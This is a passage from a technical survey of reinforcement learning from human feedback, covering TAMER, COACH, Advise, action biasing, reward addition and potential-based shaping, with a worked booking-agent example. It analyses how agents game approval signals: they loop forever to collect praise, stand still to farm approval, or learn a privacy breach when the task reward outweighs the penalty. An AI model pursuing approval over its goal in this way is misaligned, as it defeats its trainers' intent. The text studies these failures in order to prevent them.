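TAMER and Advise both assume that an action deserves the same feedback however well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and people rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. They first learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, then watched three runs.

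The dog ignored all feedback. Its behaviour differed between participants only in the first two runs. In the last run it always took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. People who had previously seen a bad dog praised the first step of that run, giving it an average rating of 9.8, while those who had seen an alright or good dog criticised it, with average ratings of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had already reported in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people change how they teach as they form an idea of the learner.

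MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, judged by the trainer's standards, and V(s) is its average over the agent's usual choices in that state. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the agent's habit. MacGlashan and colleagues use an example with three actions to show how praise can turn into punishment, and the booking agent works the same way:

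| Action | Value to the trainer | Advantage if the agent nearly always reads out bookings | Advantage if it nearly always asks for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out another customer's booking | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Repeat the date | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ask for the time | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A trainer who is used to breaches praises the agent for repeating the date, but criticizes it for doing so once it has learned to ask for the time. As asking for the time becomes routine, the trainer praises it less and eventually stops.

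The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of 0, but people gave it −18.3. The formula also implies that people should have been harshest when a good dog got worse, but they weren't. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the best possible route as well as with its past behaviour.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no model of the trainer. It uses each piece of feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

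θ ← θ + η × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that common actions get feedback more often.

Suppose the booking agent uses softmax with a temperature of 1 and has a separate preference for each of its four actions, all equal at first. The agent reads out a stranger's booking, and the trainer gives −1. With η = 0.4, the preference for that action falls by 0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.3 and the other three rise by 0.1 each. The probability of another breach drops from 25% to about 18%. The sign of the feedback alone determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, so weak praise cannot cause the TurtleBot's mistake.

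If f equals either the advantage or Q, the average update follows the slope of the expected return, and the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change helps. The two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Because the action probabilities must add up to 1, V(s) cancels out of the average update.

On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. This is encouraging, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for, judging actions relative to the robot's current behaviour and giving less feedback as it improved.

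### Which algorithms learn from which feedback

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when trainers give a different kind of feedback from the kind an algorithm assumes. It considers trainers who give the immediate task reward for each step, trainers who give 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other ("policy feedback"), and trainers who give the advantage. It covers TAMER, COACH, Q-learning (a close relative of SARSA that sums reward over time) and its own variant, E-COACH. E-COACH credits feedback to every earlier action in the episode and multiplies feedback that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ.

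| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Policy feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learns the best policy | Learns the trainer's policy | No proof, but worked in a small test |
| TAMER | Fails | Works if it explores enough | No proof, and struggled in the test |
| COACH | Can settle on a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

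One of their examples shows why TAMER fails with immediate reward. Going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then another 10. Going left is better when the discount factor γ is above 0.6, because 4 + 10γ is then more than 10. TAMER compares only the immediate ratings, 10 and 4, so it goes right whatever γ is. COACH also ignores γ, but it makes the opposite mistake of going left even when γ is low.

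E-COACH has the best record in the table, but "converges" means only that it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot where learning can stall. The proof for policy feedback also sums an endless series of 1s. In a task that ends at a goal, the learner can again go in loops to collect praise, as Q-learning did in MacGlashan and colleagues' small grid when the simulated trainer rewarded each correct step.

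The two papers disagree somewhat about TAMER and advantage feedback. In MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, TAMER did very badly at first. A typical run nearly caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but 29% of runs never improved. However, they tested a simplified version of TAMER that added each rating to a running total, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the rating. Shah and colleagues think TAMER could succeed if its model keeps up with the changing ratings, because the best action always has the highest advantage.

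TAMER's clearest failure may be uncommon in practice, since Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually give immediate task reward. Overall, the evidence favours treating feedback as a comment on the action over treating it as reward to be summed. TAMER suits short sessions in which a trainer rates each action by a steady standard, and it has been tested in the most experiments with ordinary people. Advise is a good choice for simple right-or-wrong labels when someone can estimate their reliability. COACH fits trainers who praise improvement and then stop giving feedback, though the evidence that people behave this way is stronger than the evidence that COACH works with ordinary trainers.

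### When a trainer stops objecting

Feedback that depends on the agent's habits is a problem for safety, because behavior that is better than usual can still be unacceptable. Suppose the booking agent stops reading out strangers' full bookings and reads out only their names. A trainer might well approve of the improvement. TAMER treats the approval as a good rating for disclosing names, and Advise treats it as evidence that disclosing names is right. COACH also makes disclosing names more likely, and the trainer has to object later to correct this. The advantage doesn't discourage a settled habit either. In the booking table, an agent that nearly always reads out bookings gets an advantage of 0 for doing it again.

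Once the breach is rare, a trainer who followed the advantage formula would punish it more severely than before, giving −2 in the booking example. Real trainers may not notice the breach, or may have stopped giving feedback by then. Li and colleagues note that people in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Cederborg and colleagues' participants gave no feedback 30% of the time, even though they had only short videos to rate.

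The original TAMER, COACH and the basic version of Advise learn nothing from silence, so they keep what they learned from earlier feedback. But ignoring silence is not always best for performance. In the Pac-Man study, agents learned faster when they counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence meant the action could have been better. Cederborg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the recorded actions were better than random.

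Counting silence as approval would be dangerous for the booking agent. After four disapprovals from a trainer who is right 80% of the time, Advise gives the breach a 0.4% chance of being right. If the agent then repeats the breach twice and the trainer says nothing, that rises to about 6%. After four such repeats it is back to 50%, and the agent has lost everything it learned from the disapprovals, even though the trainer still objects. Treating silence as a rating of 0, as the later version of TAMER does, has a milder effect. With η = 0.2, five repeats without feedback move a prediction of −1 to about −0.33.

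A designer could make the agent adjust more slowly to feedback, but it would then also respond more slowly when the trainer wants something different. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes as unresolved the relationship between how fast such guidance adapts and how stably the agent learns. For unacceptable actions, a safer option is a separate button whose effect neither silence nor later praise can cancel. The trainer would then need a way to undo it, because one accidental press could rule out a good action for the rest of training.

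## Combining the human signal with the task reward

The trainer's approval and the task reward each contain information that the other lacks. TAMER+RL is Knox and Stone's name for methods that use both. The designer has to decide whether the human-signal model (Ĥ) changes the reward, the action values, or only the choice of action. This decision affects how fast the agent learns and whether a trainer's warning takes effect before or only after the agent makes the mistake.

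### Eight ways to use the human-signal model

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight methods for combining the human signal with the task reward. In each, a new agent learned from the task reward with the help of a fixed Ĥ, taken from a TAMER agent that a person had already trained. The new agent used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that applies each correction to the latest action and, in shrinking amounts, to earlier ones.

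| Method | Formula | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward addition | R′ = R + βĤ(s, a) | The reward |
| Extra feature | Ĥ(s, a) joins the list of features | The inputs from which the agent computes Q |
| Starting values | Q(s, a) ≈ βĤ(s, a) before learning starts | The initial action values |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), everywhere | The choice of action and the updates to Q |
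| Extra action | A′ = A plus the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a) | The set of actions |
| Action biasing | action = the a with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The choice of action only |
| Control sharing | with probability β, action = the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a) | The choice of action only |
| Potential-based shaping | R′ = R + β × (change in φ), where φ(s) = the highest Ĥ(s, a) in state s | The reward, through a score for each state |

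To set the starting values, Knox and Stone fitted Q to 100,000 random state-action pairs before the agent received any task reward. The extra action copies whatever the TAMER agent would do in the current state, and the designer picks its initial value. Under control sharing, when Ĥ determines the action, SARSA(λ) keeps learning as if it had chosen that action itself. Potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged, rewards the agent for moving to a state where the best available action has a higher predicted approval.

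Knox and Stone treated the task reward as the only definition of good behaviour and Ĥ as temporary help, so they cut β by 2% after each episode in reward addition, action biasing and control sharing. They kept the SARSA(λ) settings that worked best without human help. They wanted tools that a designer could add to an existing agent without rebuilding it.

### The Mountain Car test

Knox and Stone tested the combinations on Mountain Car, using two of the models that the 19 trainers had produced in the earlier experiment, one from a trainer near the middle of the group and one from the best trainer. They ran each combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes per run. For methods with an adjustable weight, they tried four to six values and reported the best, so those results reflect a well-chosen β.

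They also varied the initial action values. Optimistic agents started with every Q-value at 0, which is better than any real outcome because each step gives a reward of −1. Pessimistic agents started at about −120, slightly below a good policy's return.

Action biasing with pessimistic starting values earned the most reward over the full 500 episodes with both models, and essentially tied for first over the last 100. Control sharing came second over the full run. Reward addition and Q augmentation also beat SARSA(λ) alone. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more over the full run than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's model, which performed well from the first episode.

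Longer training did not make up for the lack of human feedback. Knox and Stone trained SARSA(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, and by the end it averaged a reward of about −103 per episode with optimistic starting values and −99 with pessimistic ones. Almost all the combinations with pessimistic starting values that had outperformed it after 500 episodes were still ahead.

The other four methods did worse. Adding Ĥ as a feature hurt performance with both models, probably because a single correction to that feature's weight changes the action values in every state. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse with the typical one. Changing the starting values helped slightly at most. All three methods alter the structure or initial state of the Q model, and Knox and Stone suspect that the settings they had tuned for the original model suited the altered ones less well.

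Potential-based shaping had the least effect. It uses only one number per state, so it discards the ranking of actions within that state. This suggests that trainers' feedback mostly contains information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are good to be in. Another possible reason is that the trainers had adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about how good a state is.

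### Why optimistic starting values undo the advice

SARSA(λ) on its own did better with optimistic starting values, but nearly every combination did better with pessimistic ones. Knox and Stone found the cause by tracking how Q changed at each step of the first few episodes.

Suppose that in some state the trainer approves of going left (Ĥ = 1) and disapproves of going right (Ĥ = −1), and that β = 10. Action biasing then gives left a lead of 20. The true return is −100 for left and −130 for right. An optimistic agent starts with both values at 0, so it goes left first. The value of left falls with experience, and once it drops below −20, the agent switches to right, which still has a value of 0 because the agent has never tried it. To find out that right is worse, the agent has to take the action the trainer warned against repeatedly, until the value of that action falls to around −80.

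A pessimistic agent starts with both action values at −120. When it goes left, the value of left rises towards −100, while the value of right stays at −120. The agent then tries right only when it picks an action at random.

A larger β would work for longer. With β = 60, the optimistic agent in this example would keep going left even after learning the true value, but if β shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls below the necessary 50 within ten episodes.

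Optimistic starting values are useful in ordinary reinforcement learning because they push the agent to try every action. If one of the actions is unacceptable, they push the agent towards a training violation, and following the trainer's advice makes this push stronger. A pessimistic starting value such as −120, however, is pessimistic only compared with a good policy. If Ĥ leads to poor behaviour, the values of the advised actions fall below −120 and the agent starts to try other actions. This helps when the trainer was wrong about how to climb the hill.

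### A second task and a range of weights

Results from one task with a hand-picked β are weak evidence, so Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the Mountain Car test with the four successful methods and added a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright and gets +1 for every step on which the pole stays close to vertical. One of the researchers trained Ĥ for this task. The runs lasted 150 episodes.

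A method counted as a full success only if it outperformed both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing met all four conditions on both tasks. Q augmentation met them on cart pole but earned significantly less reward than action biasing and control sharing. Reward addition made no significant difference to cart-pole performance, even at the best β tested.

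Action biasing and control sharing, the two best-performing methods, were also the least sensitive to the choice of β, followed by Q augmentation and then reward addition. Knox and Stone compared how each method performed at its worst β, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any value worked on both tasks. Low sensitivity is a practical advantage outside a simulator, where the agent has to explore in the real world with every bad β the designer tries.

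Knox and Stone's explanation is that methods do better when they affect the choice of action more directly and interfere less with the updates to Q. The human signal is meant to guide exploration. Reward addition does this indirectly, by changing the reward, which affects the agent's actions only once Q has been updated. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration immediately and let the agent learn accurate values from its experience.

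Q augmentation does both, which would explain its middling results. If the agent replaces Q with Q + βĤ throughout the SARSA correction, the term in brackets becomes:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β [γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)]

The last part behaves like an extra reward for moving from an action with low predicted approval to one with high predicted approval. The agent therefore gets the same direct guidance as under action biasing, but what it learns from its actions also changes.

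The explanation fits all the results, but the results come from one learning algorithm and two small simulated tasks. The reward totals also leave out the episodes in which people trained the TAMER agents. This hardly matters in a simulator, but for a robot or a phone service, the total should include any violations during that earlier training.

### The booking agent under each method

Suppose the booking agent already has an accurate Ĥ. It gives −1 to reading out another customer's booking and 0 to the other three actions. All action values start at 0. With softmax at a temperature of 1, the breach has a probability of 25% without human help. Action biasing with β = 4 lowers its score from 0 to −4, and the probability becomes:

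exp(−4) / [3 × exp(0) + exp(−4)] = 0.018 / 3.018 ≈ 0.6%

The agent then learns from the task reward that breaches lead to bookings. Say that the Q of the breach reaches 0.9 and the others reach 0.6. The table shows the chance of a breach per call at both stages, with β = 4 for reward addition and action biasing, β = 0.9 for control sharing, and ε = 0.1:

| Method | First call, softmax | First call, ε-greedy | After learning, softmax | After learning, ε-greedy |
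|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 25% | 25% | 31% | 92.5% |
| Reward addition | 25% | 25% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Action biasing | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Control sharing | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.3% |

Reward addition and action biasing lead to the same final behavior but differ during training. Under reward addition, Ĥ reaches the agent only as part of the reward for an action it has just taken. The model may predict strong disapproval from the outset, but the agent's Q for the breach stays at 0 until it commits one, and it learns only gradually after that. If the caller books anyway, the combined reward is 1 − 4 = −3, and with a step size of 0.1 the Q of the breach drops to −0.3. The chance of another breach under softmax is still about 20%. Action biasing uses Ĥ to choose actions, so it discourages the breach before the first attempt. Reward addition therefore wastes a few turns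 when an action is merely poor, but when an action is unacceptable it allows a series of training violations that the designer had enough information to avoid.

Under ε-greedy, action biasing corrects only the greedy choice, so an agent that would have breached privacy in 925 of 1,000 calls now does so in 25. Those 25 come from the random draws, which ignore Ĥ, so no value of β will reduce them. The designer has to restrict the random draws as well, for example by excluding every action whose predicted approval is below −0.5. This amounts to blocking those actions, and it works only as well as Ĥ predicts approval. Knox and Stone's agents used ε-greedy, but random actions were not dangerous in Mountain Car or cart pole.

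Under softmax, 0.6% to 0.8% per call still amounts to six to eight breaches in 1,000 calls.

The right β also depends on the size of the task reward. If the reward for a booking were 20 instead of 1, the breach would be worth 18 and the alternatives 12. This gap of 6 is larger than the penalty of 4, so a greedy agent would choose the breach again. In the Mountain Car experiments, where returns are around −100, the most influential settings of action biasing that still worked had a β of about 100.

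Control sharing doesn't have this problem because β is a probability, and the magnitudes of Q and Ĥ are never combined or compared. But the trainer's warning has no effect when the task learner chooses the action. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2% per episode, as in the 2010 experiments, an ε-greedy agent whose greedy choice is harmless still commits about 24 of the original 25 breaches.

### Learning from both signals at once

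All of this assumes that the trainer has finished before the agent starts learning from the task reward. In many settings, the trainer would rather step in when something goes wrong. The agent then has to update Ĥ and Q together, and a fixed schedule for β no longer makes sense because the trainer may step in at episode 1 or episode 60.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) tried this with reward addition and action biasing in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They gave feedback for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of ordinary learning, and each agent ran for 500 episodes in total. Each combination of trainer, method and starting point had ten sessions, making 120 in all.

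Action biasing beat SARSA(λ) at every start time, although its advantage in the group that started latest is uncertain after correcting for differences in the car's starting positions. Action-biasing agents averaged a reward between −98 and −104 per episode, compared with −131 to −162 for reward addition.

Reward addition failed in an odd way. It helped while the trainer was there. Then, within 50 episodes of the end of training, performance collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues trace the delay to the way SARSA(λ) builds up its estimates. When the agent adds Ĥ to the reward, it learns the sum of two quantities:

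Q = (expected total of future R) + β × (expected total of future Ĥ)

At first, the agent's estimate of total future approval is close to the immediate approval, which is a good guide. As the agent updates each estimate from the next one, the estimates cover more of the future, and the agent begins to prefer routes that collect approval over routes that reach the top. Agents that maximised predicted approval with a high discount factor went round in circles for the same reason.

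Action biasing replaces the second total with Ĥ(s, a) alone, as if future approval had a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues point out that the two methods are the ends of a scale and that a designer could choose a discount factor for the human signal in between, but they tested only the ends.

Some of the models from these sessions were badly flawed. A TAMER agent using one of them would have driven back and forth forever from certain starting positions. Action-biasing agents with such a model did as well as the others because they learned from the task reward to leave the loop. This suggests that action biasing can tolerate trainers' errors, but the same mechanism allows the task learner to override a correct warning if the forbidden action earns enough reward.

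To set β, the researchers adapted the eligibility trace, a running record that SARSA(λ) uses to track which features were active recently. Their version records where the trainer has been active. Each feature fᵢ of the current state and action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has a trace eᵢ. In the 2012 version, the traces change as follows:

during training: eᵢ ← the smaller of 1 and eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ

otherwise: eᵢ ← eᵢ × a decay factor just below 1

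The agent then computes the weight for the current situation:

β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The constant c is the highest value β can take. Suppose c = 100 and there are two features, one for being near the valley floor and one for being near the top. The trainer has been correcting the agent on the valley floor, so the traces are 1 and 0. Near the floor, with features 0.8 and 0.2, β is 80. Near the top, with features 0.1 and 0.9, β is 10, and the agent relies mainly on what it has learned from the task reward. With the decay factor from 2011, 0.9998 per step, β falls to about a tenth of its value over 100 episodes without training.

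The 2011 version raised the traces to full strength as soon as feedback arrived. The gradual version lets the agent keep showing the trainer what it has already learned, so the trainer can praise the good parts and criticise the rest. Knox and Stone also wanted the agent to behave steadily, which is harder under control sharing. An agent that switches between two policies from step to step may do several good and bad things within a second, and the trainer can't rate them separately.

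The gradual version is a poor fit for unacceptable actions. Action biasing keeps separate traces for each action, so the weight on a warning about an action grows only when the agent takes that action or one that shares its features. One step raises β to at most a fifth of its maximum. The booking agent would have to commit several breaches under supervision before the trainer's objection carried full weight, and that weight would start to fade once the trainer left.

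In the 2012 test of the gradual version, one of the researchers trained agents on Mountain Car and cart pole with action biasing and control sharing, starting either immediately or after 20 or 25 episodes. Each condition had only three runs, because every run needed its own session of 8 to 15 minutes. Both methods outperformed SARSA(λ) on both tasks, and even the weakest condition, control sharing on cart pole with a late start, earned almost double the reward of SARSA(λ). Three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, and the 2011 sessions are better evidence for action biasing in Mountain Car.

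Agents earned more reward overall when human training started early. But they made better use of that training if they had already learned something from the task reward. When Knox and Stone compared equal numbers of episodes from the start of human training, agents that started it later did better in three of four comparisons and about the same in the other.

### DQN-TAMER: slow, patchy feedback

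*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) uses action biasing with neural networks. It trains one network to estimate Q from the task reward, using deep Q-learning (DQN), and a separate network to estimate Ĥ in the manner of Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), except when it picks an action at random. The weight β starts at 1 and shrinks slightly at every step.

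They were mainly interested in trainers who behave like people. They wrote a program that rated actions as +1 or −1, often responded a step or two late, stayed silent part of the time, and in some tests stopped giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes. The agent did not know the true distribution of delays and assumed that delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely.

The experiments used two small grid games. In Maze, the agent had to find a goal on an 8-by-8 board with walls. In Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the correct corner. The program acting as trainer gave positive feedback for any step that shortened the distance to the target, measured as if there were no walls. It must therefore have given negative feedback for some correct steps around obstacles, which makes it more realistic than a perfect trainer.

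Arakawa and colleagues compared four agents, averaging over 30 trials:

| Agent | Signals it uses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Task reward | Learned slowly |
| DQN with reward addition | Both | Beat DQN when feedback was prompt, but only matched it when feedback was late |
| Deep TAMER | Human signal | Did particularly badly with infrequent feedback, and stopped improving when the trainer left |
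| DQN-TAMER | Both | Did best, and kept improving after the trainer left |

The poor performance of reward addition agrees with Knox and Stone's results, but the two agents also differed in how they handled delayed feedback. The reward-addition agent added feedback to the reward as it arrived, so it credited late feedback to the wrong action. DQN-TAMER used a feedback model that accounted for delay. A fairer test would have given both agents the same Ĥ and varied only where it entered the algorithm.

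The DQN-TAMER paper also reports a demonstration, without a comparison group, in which a small robot car learned to get through a real maze by watching its trainer's face. A camera and a classifier turned a happy expression into +1 and anger, disgust, fear, contempt or sadness into −1. The car learned the maze even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. DQN-TAMER agents still acted at random on at least 10% of steps, so a booking agent built this way would still make the 25 random breaches in 1,000 calls.

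### FRESH: reward addition with safeguards

Reward addition can work well with enough precautions. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used it to train agents to play two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, from screen images. A person reviewed recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad. The person could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

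A neural network with ten output branches for actions and ten for states learned to predict these labels. Each branch trained on a different random sample, so the branches agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The agent used a prediction only if the disagreement was small enough. It then learned from this reward:

R′ = R + 0.2 × (1 if the action matches the predicted best action) + 0.1 × (1 if the next state looks good)

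In Bowling, the agents reached an average score of 187, compared with 70.5 for an advanced version of DQN and about 154 for a human expert. In Skiing, they matched the expert at around −4,400 points, while the automatic methods did poorly even after more than 100 million frames. Bowling agents with a single branch, and therefore no measure of disagreement, scored below the expert. Labels on states alone were not enough to teach the game, which fits the earlier finding that potential-based shaping, which gives each state one score, added little.

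The gain from combining signals was smaller than these figures suggest. Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER, which ignores the task reward, scored about 180 in Bowling. When they added human approval to the reward, agents early in training stayed in one place to collect it, a common problem with this approach. The researchers fixed this by penalizing the agent whenever the screen hardly changed, which suits games where the agent should never stand still.

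FRESH would be a poor guard against unacceptable actions. About five in six of the labels were "bad", but the added reward is never negative, so an agent misses the same bonus whether its action is terrible or slightly worse than the best one. Suppose that asking for a time leads to a booking in 60% of calls, while breaching privacy leads to one in 90%. With the bonus for actions, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the breach is still worth 0.9, so the agent learns to breach privacy. Like Deep TAMER, FRESH also begins with random play, which lasts 100 episodes.

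### The same choice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about where to put the human signal. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes methods that turn advice into rewards, preferences among actions, a direct influence on the decision, or part of the policy. It makes advice part of the policy to bias exploration. Bahrpeyma (2026) similarly distinguishes between adding to the reward, replacing it, and guiding the agent by other means.

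Researchers still add the human signal to the task reward, and they still have to choose its weight, β, carefully. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a robot arm with seven joints that learned to reach past obstacles while a person watched. Electrodes on the person's scalp picked up the brain's response to an error, and the researchers used the decoded signal to shape the reward. The arm learned faster than with the task reward alone, and for some values of β it also had a higher success rate.

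*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested reward addition on a simulated off-road robot. People compared 350 pairs of recorded routes, rather than rating single actions, and ticked reasons for their choices, such as a safe distance from obstacles. A model trained on these answers scored each step. With β = 0.2, the trained robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, up from 67.5% with the task reward alone.

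How the researchers trained the model made as much difference as whether they used one:

| Training of the human-reward model | Success, β = 0.1 | Success, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Comparisons, with a penalty on large or jumpy scores | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% |

A model trained on comparisons alone gave no improvement at either weight. The best version depended on β, but the full version kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both weights. Nayak and colleagues did not test action biasing. They evaluated only finished policies, so it is unknown how often the robot hit something while learning.

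Other recent methods use the human signal to guide exploration. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) let people say how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". With these hints, the agents needed less experience on two tasks with sparse rewards. The researchers also used the hints to teach a navigation policy in the real world.

*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) replaces the person with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. The model suggests actions, and an extra term in training makes the agent more likely to take them. The term switches off when the suggestion matches the action that the agent's value estimates already favour. Otherwise, the agent would put too much probability on the suggested action and stop exploring. Exploring less would lead to fewer mistakes of every kind, but the agent would also repeat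 any mistake in the model's suggestions.

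## Whether the human signal changes the final behaviour

Knox and Stone intended the human-signal model Ĥ to provide "guidance but not an objective". Adding Ĥ to the task reward can defeat that purpose, because the agent may learn to pursue approval over the task. Other methods provably leave the task's best policy unchanged. That is good when the trainer is giving tips, but bad when the trainer objects to something the task reward doesn't measure.

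### When approval outweighs the goal

Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal worth 5, the task gives no other reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away from it, and the agent adds these ratings to the task reward with β = 1. Walking straight to the goal earns:

1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × (1 + 5) ≈ 7.4

Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step:

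1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

The best policy for the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal, although the trainer never praised a step in the wrong direction. Even when the agent is one step from the goal, it earns 6 by finishing and about 9.7 by turning back to resume the loop.

The result depends on numbers the designer may not know in advance. The agent would finish if the goal were worth 9, if β were 0.5, or if the discount factor γ were 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the goal would have to be worth about 49, and with γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

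Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while teaching an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

If the trainer in the three-step example gave −1 for each step back, the endless loop would be worth only about 0.5. But people rarely balance praise and punishment this evenly. Knox and Stone report that in Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst.

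Knox and Stone call a loop that earns net approval a positive circuit. In their maze experiment, they searched for such loops in the models learned from 42 trainers. They report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that 35 models contained at least one. Even among the trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created one.

Trainers tried to adapt, but success still fell as the discount factor rose. Most trainers whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key worked.

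In the Mountain Car analysis, a designer who monitored only total approval would have thought training at γ = 1 was going well. Under all 19 human-signal models, agents received more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though every agent at γ = 1 had the worst possible task score.

Knox and Stone reject the idea of making every rating negative so that the agent finishes quickly, because it assumes that every way of ending an episode is a success. If a crash also ends the episode, the agent can avoid further negative ratings by crashing.

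The researchers had more success with a version of the maze where reaching the goal sends the robot back to the start, so that finishing no longer cuts off future praise. In this version, looking further ahead helped. Of the 19 agents that learned the maze with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test positions off the best route. When the researchers blocked the best route, nine found another way, whereas no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

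This remedy may not carry over to larger tasks, where an agent can't keep recalculating the value of every state. Knox and Stone tested an agent that mostly updated states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every state. They attribute the delay to praise, which makes familiar states look valuable while states the agent has never considered keep their starting value of 0.

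### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that cannot create this problem. The designer gives each state s a score φ(s), known as its potential, and pays the agent for the change in score:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Their theorem states that any policy that is best for R + F is also best for R alone, and vice versa. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run:

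F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −φ(s₀) + [γφ(s₁) − γφ(s₁)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γ²φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With γ = 1, the extra rewards around any loop add up to 0. With a lower discount factor, a loop can earn some extra reward, but the total over the whole run is still −φ(s₀).

In the three-step example, let each state's score be minus its distance from the goal, so the scores are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step forward now earns 0.95 × (−2) + 3 = 1.1, and a step back from there earns 0.95 × (−3) + 2 = −0.85. Both ways of behaving collect 3 in extra reward:

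| Behaviour | Task reward only | With +1 per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 10.3 | 3.0 |

The proof shows that shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. As Klassen notes, the value of any policy in that state also drops by φ(s), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. Nobody knows that before learning, but Ng and colleagues give ways to approximate it from distances and subgoals.

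The guarantee has conditions:

- The extra reward must use the same γ as the agent. Knox and Stone's 2010 version left γ out, so the theorem covers it exactly only when γ = 1.
- In a task that ends, the final state should have a score of 0. Otherwise a leftover term, γᵀφ(end), depends on the number of steps T and on how the episode ended.
- If γ = 1, every policy must eventually end the episode.
- The potential must stay fixed. If Ĥ changes during training, the terms still cancel as long as the agent subtracts the same score on leaving a state that it added on arriving there.

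Deep reinforcement learning complicates such guarantees. Bahrpeyma examines when they still hold with replay buffers, which reuse old experience, and reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training.

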